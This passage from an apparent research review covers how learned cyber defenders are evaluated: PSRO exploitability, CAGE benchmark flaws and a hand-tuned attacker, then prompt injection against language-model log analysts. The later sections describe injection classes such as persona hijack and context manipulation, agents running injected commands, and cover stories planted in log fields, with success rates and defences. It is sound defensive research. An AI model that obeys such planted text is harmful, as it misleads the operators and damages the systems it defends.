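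The results in the table now come from simulation too, and they take a lot of computation. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) explains that PSRO has to estimate a result for every pairing of a defender with an attacker. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 pairings, and each needs many full games. Running fewer games makes the errors in the estimates larger. If no estimate is wrong by more than τ, then at the equilibrium PSRO finds, neither side can gain more than 2τ by switching to another policy in its set. Lanier and colleagues derive bounds that give little weight to errors in pairings that rarely occur at the equilibrium, and these bounds were four to six times tighter in three artificial games.

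These bounds deal with errors in measuring known policies, and an attack that training never found lies outside them. The developer in the worked example could measure every result for A1 and A2 perfectly and still know nothing about A3. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

measured exploitability = trained attacker's winnings − present attacker's winnings

true exploitability = best possible attacker's winnings − present attacker's winnings

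Leaving aside errors of measurement, the first is only a lower bound on the second, because a better attacker may exist.

The stopping rule has the same weakness. If the attacker's training in the first round fails to discover A3, PSRO finds no improvement for either side and stops. It returns the mix of D1 and D2 with a measured exploitability of zero, as it would if A3 did not exist. The exact algorithm's guarantee no longer holds, because PSRO stops when training fails to find a better strategy, even if one exists.

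### A negative exploitability on CAGE 2

In their 2024 survey, Palmer and colleagues named limiting a defender's exploitability as one of three open problems for learned network defence, the other two being the very large numbers of observations and of actions. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied double oracle with learned best responses to such defenders, making two changes to improve the search.

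One change speeds up training by adding a bonus to the reward for progress towards the goal. Careless bonuses can distort what an agent learns, as happened when Meijer's attacker took a host, lost it and took it again for the points. Palmer and colleagues use potential-based shaping, which avoids this by taking the bonus back when the progress is lost. Lanier and Vorobeychik use the same technique for CyGym's attacker, with a bonus based on the fraction of hosts it has compromised:

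bonus = weight × (0.99 × fraction now − fraction one step earlier)

If the fraction rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the attacker gains 0.096 times the weight. If it then falls back to 0.3, the attacker loses 0.103 times the weight, for a net loss of 0.007 times the weight. Bonuses of this form can help a learner find a best response, and they provably don't change which policy is best.

The other change is to search for best responses with several learning methods instead of one. This reduces the risk of relying on a single poor learner, because one method may find an attack that another misses. However, methods that explore in similar ways may all miss the same attack.

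*AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles from the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, reports results for a framework of this kind developed by BAE Systems. The framework produces a group of defenders and chooses among them at random, with probabilities taken from the equilibrium. On CAGE 2, against attackers trained with PPO, measured exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In a second simulator, PrimAITE, a genetic algorithm produced the attackers by keeping and varying the most successful candidates, and exploitability fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The two simulators score games on different scales, so the sizes of these numbers are not comparable.

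True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker's best response is at least as good as keeping its present strategy, which gains zero. The figure of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker won 12.5 points less than the attackers it was supposed to improve on. Its training had failed, either because the defender had become hard to beat or because the learner was not good enough to beat it.

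Miles correctly explains that a value of zero or less means the attacker found no approximate best response. But the poster describes the result as "red unable to win" (red is the attacker), which the measurement does not establish. It also calls the change a 132% reduction, although true exploitability can fall by at most 100%. The result is still useful, because at the start a PPO attacker could gain at least 39.52 points by adapting to the defender, and by the end the same kind of attacker could gain nothing.

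A different kind of attacker might have done better, as Trident did against HMARL4. If the defender's extra losses count as the attacker's gain, HMARL4's measured exploitability was −626 with the PPO attacker and 1,301 with Trident.

### Does wider training help?

CyGym gives one comparison, using a game that Lanier and Vorobeychik modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign. According to US agencies, the campaign has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. The simulated network starts with 10 devices and can grow to 20. At the start of each 30-step game, the attacker has compromised 40% of the active devices and owns five more that the defender can't clean.

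Their method is a version of PSRO that searches for better responses rather than the best ones, because there are too many combinations of devices and exploits to compare. They tested the resulting defender against three simple alternatives, with an attacker that held one zero-day exploit. The random defender picks an action at random, and the preset one scans every seven days and resets the whole network every 30. The table gives the defender's average score, where higher is better:

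| Defender | Against the equilibrium attacker | Against a random attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −32.4 | −23.7 |
| Random | −73.2 | −62.1 |
| No defence | −108.4 | −68.1 |
| Preset routine | −1,500.1 | −1,470.8 |

The equilibrium defender does best against both attackers. The second column is more informative because an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to do well against an opponent that doesn't play its own equilibrium strategy. The preset defender did nearly 1,470 points worse, but it also lost 1,486.4 points when the attacker took no action, so nearly all of its loss came from its own routine. None of the alternatives was trained in the ordinary way against scripts, so the experiment shows that game-based training can produce a sensible defender, but not that it produces a better one than CAGE-style training would.

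CyGym also shows that a game can be far from zero-sum. In a version without zero-days, the equilibrium attacker scored 1,328 against the equilibrium defender but only 840 against the preset one. The preset defender also scored much worse than the equilibrium defender, because its constant resets hurt both sides. A developer who judged defences only by the attacker's score would therefore have chosen the worse defender.

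An attacker that moved at random scored 1,044 against the preset defender, more than the equilibrium attacker's 840. PSRO trains its attackers against a particular mix of defenders, and they can be weak against other defenders. Someone who used them to test a new defender could easily underestimate how exploitable it is.

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods more fairly, but in a much more abstract game with no hosts, exploits or alerts. Two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. In each step, a player can do nothing, check who holds the resource, or take it. Checking lowers the player's score, and taking usually lowers it more. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a defender can lose the resource without knowing it.

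The researchers scripted a range of players. Some take the resource at regular intervals or in bursts, some become more likely to act the longer they have waited, and others respond to how aggressive their opponent is. A defender trained by PSRO, which they call Flip-PSRO, earned an average reward of 31 against the pool of scripts used in training, compared with 13.8 for the best scripted defender and 23 for iterated best response, a simpler method that normally trains each new policy against only the opponent's latest one.

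The difference grew against opponents that had not appeared in training, where Flip-PSRO earned 32 on average and iterated best response earned 14. This is good evidence that training against a varied mix of opponents helps a defender cope with a new one. But the new opponents were also scripts, written without reference to the defender, so the scores of 31 and 32 don't measure exploitability or show how Flip-PSRO would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

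Training against more than one type of attacker can also work without a search for an equilibrium. In another project that Miles, Farmer and colleagues summarise, a team of agents learned to defend simulated ship control systems against combinations of two attackers. One moved at random through the network, and the other knew the system and went for a target. The defenders won more than 95% of the time even when they saw only 75% of the alerts. Miles, Farmer and colleagues give no result against a third type of attacker, so it is unclear whether the team could handle one it had not trained against.

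### What caution costs

There is a reasonable case against preparing for the worst attacker. In the worked example, if A3 never appears, a developer who chooses D3 loses 5 in every game instead of the 4 that the mix of D1 and D2 would have lost, a 25% increase with no benefit. On a real network, the extra losses would be interrupted work, and the people affected might well switch the defender off.

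PoolFlip shows how a defender can keep control and still do badly. The defender's score in each step is the value of the resources it holds, minus the cost of its action. Suppose that holding a server is worth 1 point a step and retaking it costs 5. A defender that retakes the server in every step would lose 4 points each time, even with no attacker. To break even, it can retake the server at most once every five steps. Cadet and colleagues therefore consider both how long a defender holds the resource and the cost of its actions.

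The trained defenders in CyGym make a similar trade-off. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of completed work, the equilibrium defender scanned less often, because defensive actions delay work. When they raised the penalty for defensive actions far enough, it stopped defending. It also scanned less on larger networks, where each scan covers a smaller share of the machines, although more machines were then compromised. A defender can therefore leave intrusions alone because, under the scoring its owner chose, it would lose more by stopping them than it would gain.

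The case for accepting some risk depends on A3 staying rare, but attackers choose whether to use it. Common attackers, who use the same tools against thousands of networks, won't switch to A3 just because one company's defender is weak against it. But an attacker that has studied this defender will, since A3 wins 12 and the alternatives win 4. For that attacker, the share x is close to one, however rare A3 has been in the past. Records of earlier attacks are a poor guide because attackers had no reason to use A3 before this defender went into service.

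A developer can also choose a mix between the two extremes. Suppose the defender uses D3 in a share r of games and divides the rest evenly between D1 and D2. It then loses 4 + r to A1 or A2, and 12 − 7r to A3. When r is one half, it loses 4.5 to the common attacks and 8.5 to A3. Each extra 0.1 lost to the common attacks reduces the worst loss by 0.7, which seems worthwhile in this example. A different table would give a different rate, and if a worst case exists only because of a fault in the simulator, accepting higher losses elsewhere to avoid it has no benefit.

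This also means that to choose between defenders, the developer needs to know the average loss to the attackers it expects, the worst loss anyone has found, and roughly how thorough the search for it was.

### Attackers after training ends

Even if a developer avoids all four mistakes, training may underestimate later attackers. For example, a developer may have good reason to leave out an attack that requires rare skill, but that attack may become common once software can carry it out.

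Miles, Farmer and colleagues expect future threats to include large numbers of sophisticated attacks at machine speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks a related ability, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that this length doubled every four months for intrusions. It would grow eightfold in a year, so if models could do half an hour of a skilled intruder's work when the developer trained the defender, they could do four hours' worth a year later. They could then carry out some attacks that they previously could not, though the damage would not necessarily grow eightfold.

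Growth like that could make D3 a better choice than the mix. Suppose A3 takes four hours of skilled work and makes up one attack in twenty when the developer chooses the mix, which is the better defence at that share. A year later, software that can carry out A3 raises A3's share to one attack in four. The mix now loses 6 on average and D3 loses 5, although the defender hasn't changed. An estimate of x based on last year's incidents would have been too low.

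The developer might not be able to correct the mistake quickly. Miles expects military defenders to work in places where limits on connectivity, safety and security make live retraining difficult, and to face well-resourced opponents who are more likely to use novel attacks.

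## Can a benchmark score show that a defender is robust?

A developer who can't be sure what training left out needs a test that would reveal it. The usual test is a benchmark, whose score researchers also use to compare defenders. Rice and colleagues examined what that score measures in CAGE 4.

### Reproducing KEEP and H-MARL

They began by trying to reproduce the published scores of two defenders. KEEP is the graph-based design that Trident attacked under the name GNN, and H-MARL Expert (H-MARL from here on) is of the same type as HMARL3. Researchers compare newer work with these two because they are the only CAGE 4 defenders whose developers released both the code and the trained policies. Neither is the best CAGE 4 defender. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition with a score of −193.68, well behind the winner's −113.81, and none of the four teams above it released anything that others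 can run.

Rice and colleagues ran each released policy four times, using a different random seed and playing 100 games each time. KEEP averaged −191.34. H-MARL averaged −131.34, compared with its published score of −129.53. Each policy's published score falls inside the 95% interval from its new runs, and each interval is about 20 points wide. The published scores are therefore accurate records of what the simulator returns.

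### The charge for Restore

Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and a Restore takes five steps. If an agent sends another command before its current action finishes, the simulator discards the new command without an error message. If the discarded command was a Restore, the simulator still deducts a point, as it does for a Restore that runs. The reward tables in the challenge's instructions don't mention this deduction.

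KEEP and H-MARL both check whether an agent is busy before giving it a command. The table shows their results on the same 100 games with this check on, and their scores with it switched off:

| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restores sent per game | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Points lost for other reasons | 109.86 | 99.23 |
| Score with the busy check off | −286.90 | −282.41 |

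H-MARL leads by about 51 points, and about 40 of them come from sending fewer Restores. If KEEP restored less, it would probably lose more points to the attacker, so it wouldn't necessarily gain the full 40. It is also reasonable to penalize a Restore that runs, as CAGE 2 does.

A penalty for a discarded command is harder to justify. Turning the check off lowered H-MARL's score by 146 points, although its agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 games. In another test, a hand-written supervisor could see which hosts the attacker held and told KEEP's agents to restore them. The score was −520.29 when the supervisor sent orders to busy agents too and −192.84 when it waited until they were free, a difference of 327 points even though the agents carried out the same actions on the network in every game.

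### The defender's own random choices

KEEP picks each action at random, using its policy's probabilities. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these picks, so the same policy gets a different score each time it plays the same 100 games.

Rice and colleagues replayed each game with several sets of picks. KEEP's score had a standard deviation of 59.39 between replays of the same game and 21.03 between one game and another. The share of the variance that comes from the picks, including how the attacker and users respond to them, is:

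59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 3,527 ÷ 3,969 = 88.9%

A few erratic games account for part of this, and the share falls to 72% without the five most variable ones.

The same figures show how precise a published score is. A single game has a standard deviation of √3,969, or 63 points, so an average over 100 games has a standard error of 6.3. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 6.3 × √2 = 8.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation only when two defenders are at least about 17 points apart. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL is much larger. The top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart, and if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the competition did not establish which was better.

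When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling one, its score fell to −552.22, nearly three times the usual loss. An operator who made this change to make the defender more predictable would be running a much weaker defender than the one on the leaderboard.

### Wrecker

The largest change in score came from a different attacker, Wrecker. The standard attack script picks each action using a table of probabilities, which depend on how far its attack on a host has progressed. Rice and colleagues created Wrecker by rewriting this table by hand, without learning or search.

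Suppose the attacker has not yet searched a host's subnet. After scanning the host, the standard script exploits it 50% of the time and Wrecker 80%. With user access, the standard script escalates to root 50% of the time and Wrecker 90%. Once it has root, the standard script spends half its moves looking for more hosts, while Wrecker spends 95% of its moves disrupting or degrading services. The standard script chooses its next host at random, while Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on hosts where it already has root.

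KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the loss in each case. Intermediate versions of Wrecker show where KEEP's extra losses came from:

| Attacker | Weight on hosts already held | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard script | random choice | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's action table only | random choice | −316.62 |
| Wrecker variant | 4% | −325.11 |
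| Wrecker variant | 16% | −539.17 |
| Wrecker variant | 32% | −773.08 |
| Wrecker variant | 48% | −928.16 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,115.65 |

The new action table added 129 points of damage, and returning to captured hosts added another 799. Returning is a simple tactic, but the standard script wanders between hosts and rarely uses it, so nobody had seen how badly KEEP handles it. As with Trident, the score doesn't show whether the attacker captured more machines.

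Against Wrecker, a hand-written defender that could see every compromised host and restore it scored −274.88. No real defender has that information, so KEEP may not be able to match that score, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of KEEP's losses are avoidable.

Testing with more attackers can still be falsely reassuring, as it was for HMARL4. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers that come with Trident, and it lost fewer points to seven of them than to the standard script, scoring −98.52 against the mildest.

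Wrecker is still a fixed attacker and was not fitted to either defender. Its result against H-MARL is close to the −850 that Trident reached against HMARL3, which appears to be the same released policy as H-MARL. Much of the damage Trident did may therefore not have required training against the defender.

### How common are these problems?

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in research that applies deep reinforcement learning to security. Their search found 1,603 papers. They kept those from leading venues or with many citations, then narrowed these to 66 that applied the method directly to a security task. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, such as reporting a single training run or treating a partly hidden system as fully visible. The reviewers agreed on 81.5% of their ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder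 rating where the evidence was ambiguous.

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. There were 196 full cases, or about three per paper. Two thirds of the papers did too little to measure how results varied between training runs.

The review counts fixed attackers under non-stationarity, its category for failing to allow for change in the task, and gives no separate figure for them. Of the 66 papers reviewed, 23 (34.9%) had this problem fully and 13 (19.7%) in part. The most common form was to assume that others in the environment, such as an attacker, never change their behaviour. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, so it does not cover CAGE 4 defenders. The review is good evidence of a widespread habit in security research, but it does not give a rate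 for network defenders.

McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments in MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of CAGE 2. In one, they trained defenders against B-line, Meander or both, then tested each defender against all three options:

| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
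| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist lost more than five times as much to Meander as to B-line, the attacker it knew. Training on both attackers helps where each specialist is weak, but McFadden and colleagues' conclusion that it reduces the problem overstates the benefit. On the mixed test, the defender trained on both beat the B-line specialist by only 1.2 points, well within the error, and its worst result was no better than the Meander specialist's.

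Another experiment changed only who moves first. A defender trained in the original game, where the defender moves first, scored −17.2 in that game and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost much less from the opposite change, going from −15.8 to −21.0. Real networks have no turns, so a defender that depends on turn order has learned something it can't use there. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* recommends avoiding turns where possible, and otherwise testing how much their order matters.

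### Which conclusions survive?

The scores strongly support the claim that training works. With no defence, the CAGE 4 score against the standard script is −6,592.68, so KEEP prevents about 97% of the loss. H-MARL does better than KEEP against that script and also against Wrecker, where H-MARL averaged −883 and KEEP −1,143 over six runs each.

A benchmark ranking can hold even against an adaptive attacker. The four CAGE 4 defenders that Trident attacked finished in the same order as they had against the scripted attacker, although HMARL3 dropped from first to third against Trident's untrained planner. But someone who owns one defender needs to know how much an attacker could make it lose, and they can't learn that from its rank. H-MARL stayed ahead of KEEP against Wrecker but lost six times as much as its benchmark score would suggest.

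Playing 10,000 games instead of 100 against the same script would cut the standard error of KEEP's score from 6.3 points to 0.63, but it would not change the 928-point difference between the standard script and Wrecker.

### What a robustness report should state

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score to disclose five things: the exact policy, how they sampled and seeded the games, what they scored and on which scenario, the attacker, and how they counted actions. Rice and colleagues checked the competition leaderboard and four later papers for the first four items, and none disclosed all four.

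Their checklist is meant to make scores comparable, so it has no item for how hard anyone looked for a stronger attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists, comes closer. It accepts fixed attackers for early debugging but wants later ones to vary, switch strategies and adapt. The paper contains no experiments, and it shares several authors with the review of pitfalls, so the two are not independent. Still, the audit's results support the advice, and together they suggest what a report on robustness should include:

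- The attacker: what it knows about the defender, which actions it has, and whether it can adapt. Each attacker needs its own score, because an average over several mild attackers and one severe one would hide the severe one.
- The search budget: how many games the attacker played against this defender, how many methods and attempts the testers tried, and whether the damage was still rising when they stopped. They should also retest the strongest attacker on new games. KEEP's average against Wrecker has a standard error of 32.4 points, so the best of 20 equally good attackers would look about 60 points stronger than it is through luck alone.
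- The random seeds: those for the network, the policy's choices and the training runs, with the number of games and the meaning of any "±". Trident's ±1.42 for KEEP describes variation between runs of 500 games, while other papers use the same sign for variation between single games, which is far larger.
- The defender's exact version: the policy file, the code, and whether it picks actions at random. A description of the training method is not enough, since Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three seeds and got scores from −317 to −190.
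- The cost of its actions: how many Restores it requested and how many ran, and how much work users lost.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* recommends examining what happened on the network as well as the reward, such as which hosts the attacker hit and how often. These measures also need careful definitions. KEEP's Restores were correct 45.6% of the time when "correct" meant that the host was compromised just before the Restore finished, but 71.6% of the time when it meant only that there had been an alert since the host's last cleaning.

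Most of this information is available for KEEP against Wrecker, a fixed, hand-written attacker. KEEP's released policy, choosing actions at random, averaged −1,143 over six runs of 100 games and used about 74 Restores a game in the first run. This supports the claim that an attacker who knows what CAGE 4 penalises can lower KEEP's average score to −1,143 or below. Because the search budget was zero, the result gives no evidence of how much further a stronger attacker could lower it.

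## What happens when the attacker controls what the defender sees?

Wrecker and Trident caused damage without altering the defender's telemetry. On a real network, attackers also write part of that telemetry. A web server's log, for example, records the page a visitor requested, the browser they claim to use and the username they entered, all of which the visitor chooses. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for software that investigates break-ins to cloud systems, therefore separates log fields generated by the cloud provider from those supplied by the client, such as file names and request parameters.

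*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an intruder who controls a machine can drop, delay, replay, insert or alter some of the records that reach the defender. The intruder can do this to hide an attack or to provoke the defender into harming its own network.

### From a false alert to a wiped server

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single choice in CAGE 2, whether to restore one enterprise server. Suppose that training has produced this rule:

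score = −4 + 4 × (connection alert) + 2 × (process alert)

probability of Restore = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each alert counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy restores the server in 1.8% of turns when there are no alerts, in 50% when there is a connection alert, and in 88% when both alerts are present.

An attacker with root on the server has to suppress both alerts to stay there. The defender would then take an average of 56 turns to restore the server instead of about one, losing a point in each of those turns under CAGE 2's scoring.

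An attacker can provoke a harmful response with a single alert on a healthy server. If the attacker opens a suspicious connection every turn, the policy restores the server on half of the turns. Over 30 turns, the defender loses about 15 points from its own Restores.

Provoking the defender is often easier than hiding from it, because hiding requires silencing every sensor that might notice the intrusion. But provocation also tells the owner that someone hostile is active, so it suits an attacker who wants disruption more than one who wants to stay. In both cases the policy responds as it learned to, and its response would be right if the alerts were true, so more training on accurate alerts would not fix the problem.

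### Which observations can an attacker change?

In most research on misleading reinforcement-learning policies, the attacker alters the network's numerical inputs by amounts too small to look wrong. These changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. If a score depends on 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, moving every input by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. In the rule above, that would raise a 50% chance of Restore to 73%. An attacker can find the right directions most easily with access to the model's internals, but *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work in which changes calculated against one learning algorithm also misled policies trained with others.

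An attacker can't make small changes to what a CAGE 2 defender observes, because changing one bit means causing or preventing a whole alert. Detectors are more exposed because they read long files and continuous measurements. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on real files. Random or harmless padding got at most 1% of malicious files past it. Padding calculated from the network's internals got 2.6% past with one kilobyte and 16.8% with ten. Even a fully informed attacker failed with most files, though an attacker who has many files needs only one of them to get through.

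For response agents, *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) argues that the more worrying attacker acts on machines it has compromised so that untampered sensors report something misleading. Editing the defender's inputs directly is less worrying because cryptography and other measures can protect stored logs. To use compromised machines this way, the attacker has to work out which observation would mislead the defender, and then which actions on the network would produce it. The paper proposes this for defenders that are still learning, but an attacker facing a frozen policy has the same two problems.

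Very few published experiments let an attacker control what a trained network defender sees. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, falsified observations while the defender was still learning, which is a different attack. Meijer's attacker may have misled its opponent with real activity, but she could not confirm it. The ship-control defenders that Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe coped well with missing alerts, but an attacker would choose which alerts to remove. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often this attack succeeds against responders trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence on language-model defenders is much better.

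### Why text in a log can act as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the logs as one long run of text. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey the operator's part and treat the rest as data. But the model learns this distinction only approximately and has no separate mechanism to enforce it. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the markers as human-controlled switches in an otherwise continuous system. An attacker can exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which is placing text in the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

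Logs suit this attack unusually well. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the request that carries the intrusion can also carry the text meant to excuse it, and the defender's own logging delivers both. The attacker needs no password or access to the internal network.

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial logs for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious log. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then classified each event, summarised it or recommended a response. They tried four classes of injection:

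- Direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- Persona hijack falsely claims to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator.
- Context manipulation imitates the layout of the prompt, so that the log seems to end and a trusted verdict seems to follow.
- Obfuscated text makes the instruction look like encoded data.

The table gives the success rates when the prompt had no defence. Success means the model called a malicious event benign, left the attack out of its summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

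| Injection | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Persona hijack | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Context manipulation | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Obfuscated text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 95% intervals for the main rates extend about 7 to 9 points on either side, so persona hijack works on between 60% and 76% of classifications. A result of zero in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The zeros also show that this model rarely misclassified the malicious logs without persuasive added text.

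Summaries are the weak point. Context manipulation succeeded in 96% of them, though none contained an explicit benign label. The model left out the attack or described it mildly, so software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang also scripted an imitation of the model, calibrated on earlier research. It predicted that direct override would succeed in 92% of classifications, but with the real model it succeeded in 0%. Results about prompt injection go out of date quickly, and Pandey and Bhujang's results come from one small model and artificial logs.

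### When the model can run commands

A person still has to act on a misleading summary, but the agents tested in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) could issue commands themselves. They debugged cloud systems and were not intrusion defenders, but they read similar logs and had similar powers. Of the 42 log entries and reports in the test, 32 contained an injected command and 10 were harmless controls. Shah ran eight models five times on each item under three prompts. The active prompt let the agent investigate and fix problems, the passive prompt told it to report without fixing anything, and the third pressed it to act. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

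| Model | Ran the injected command, active prompt (95% interval) | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Dangerous command on harmless logs, active prompt | Ran the injected command, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
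| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's passive rate has an interval of 23.0% to 37.7%, and the upper limits for the other models are between 2.3% and 5.4%. Telling the agent not to act therefore works for most models, but the agent then repairs nothing. The third prompt had mixed effects. On the six items that tried to make the agent run an attacker's code, attacks on GPT-4o rose from 22 successes in 30 trials under the active prompt to 28 under the third, while attacks on Llama fell from 29 successes to 19.

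The intervals in the table treat all 160 trials as independent, so they are probably too narrow. GPT-4o resisted one crudely worded item in all five trials and obeyed a better disguised one in all five. If every item gave the same result in all five trials, there would be only 32 independent observations, and GPT-4o's interval would be about 17 points either side, twice as wide. The models at the top of the ranking would still be distinguishable from those at the bottom, but the order of neighbours such as Devstral and Kimi would be uncertain.

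Claude Sonnet never ran an injected command as written, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with injected logs and in none with harmless logs, so the injected text probably still influenced it. Claude Opus flagged the injection in 80% of trials and issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on injected ones. Recognising an attack did not reliably stop either model from issuing dangerous commands.

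An experiment by Pasquini and colleagues (2025) on agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems comes closer to provoked self-harm. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the attacker sent crafted requests that left misleading telemetry, and the agents responded by using their own permissions to compromise their own clusters of machines. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and evaded three tools designed to detect prompt injection.

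### Newer models and persistent attackers

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three models in commercial service with 2,569 adversarial log entries meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and the highest success rate was 88.2%. Attacks that split the text across several entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

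Canale got very different results with Gemini 4, a stronger and more recent model. Canale simulated a 200-person company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, in which software combines weak signals into alerts and a language model decides which alerts to close. Fixed, instruction-like text never made Gemini 4 close an alert about an attack, and it made a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, do so once.

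An adaptive attacker did better. A language model wrote text for the fields the intruder controlled, saw only the verdict, and tried again if it failed:

| Model under attack | Attacks closed with no added text | Share of the rest closed after one attempt | After four attempts | After eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | not tested |

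The successful text offered the model a plausible explanation, such as authorised maintenance or a routine health check, and gave it no instructions. A warning to treat every field as data does not help, because the explanation is data and the problem is that it is false. Rejecting it requires checking whether anyone authorised the work.

Gemini 4 resisted the attacker much better than flash-lite, the small model, but in a smaller test. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 24 cases (17%), with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 37%. Flash-lite closed 19 attacks through its own misjudgement, and with eight attempts the attacker got it to close 15 more, so an intruder facing a weak model may not need to deceive it.

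All of these logs were artificial, simulated or planted for the test. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour followed injected text through a real company's log pipeline. The abstract reports that some everyday fields carry the text through to an agent, but gives no success rates.

### What the countermeasures achieve

Pandey and Bhujang tested three inexpensive defences. One marks every field as untrusted data and keeps it apart from the instructions. The others add something to this, either a filter that removes suspicious phrases or a restriction of the answer to a few fixed options. The last three columns of the table show the most successful injection for each task:

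| Defence | Average, all four classes | Average, persona and context only | Worst, classification | Worst, summary | Worst, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Separation | 17.3% | 33.2% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Separation and cleaning | 13.2% | 22.5% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Separation and constrained output | 11.8% | 23.5% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang call constrained output their strongest defence because it has the lowest average over all four attack classes. But that average includes obfuscated text, which never worked and no informed attacker would use. Cleaning works as well as constrained output against the two effective classes. Classification also did worse with constrained output than with separation alone, with persona hijack rising from 15% to 33%. The model still reads the false claim before it picks an option, so restricting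 the options does not remove the claim's influence.

Each defence has a drawback. Cleaning deletes text that an investigator might need, and fixed answers omit the explanation that makes a summary useful. The published tables don't include false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether any of the defences made the model more likely to flag harmless events.

Filters that look for injected instructions did badly in Shah's test. Microsoft's caught 1 of the 32 items, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught 1 but also flagged a harmless control. The filters did catch the same text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cleaning designed for the structure of telemetry blocked the attack by Pasquini and colleagues without harming normal performance. Such cleaning would have more trouble with Canale's cover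 stories, which read like the explanations real engineers write in the same fields.

Several layers of defense work better than one, but repeated attempts can still get through. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter prompts and output checks, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% of attempts succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.916^10). Real attempts against one model are not fully independent, and ten failures might alert someone, but a low success rate per attempt does not make the model safe.

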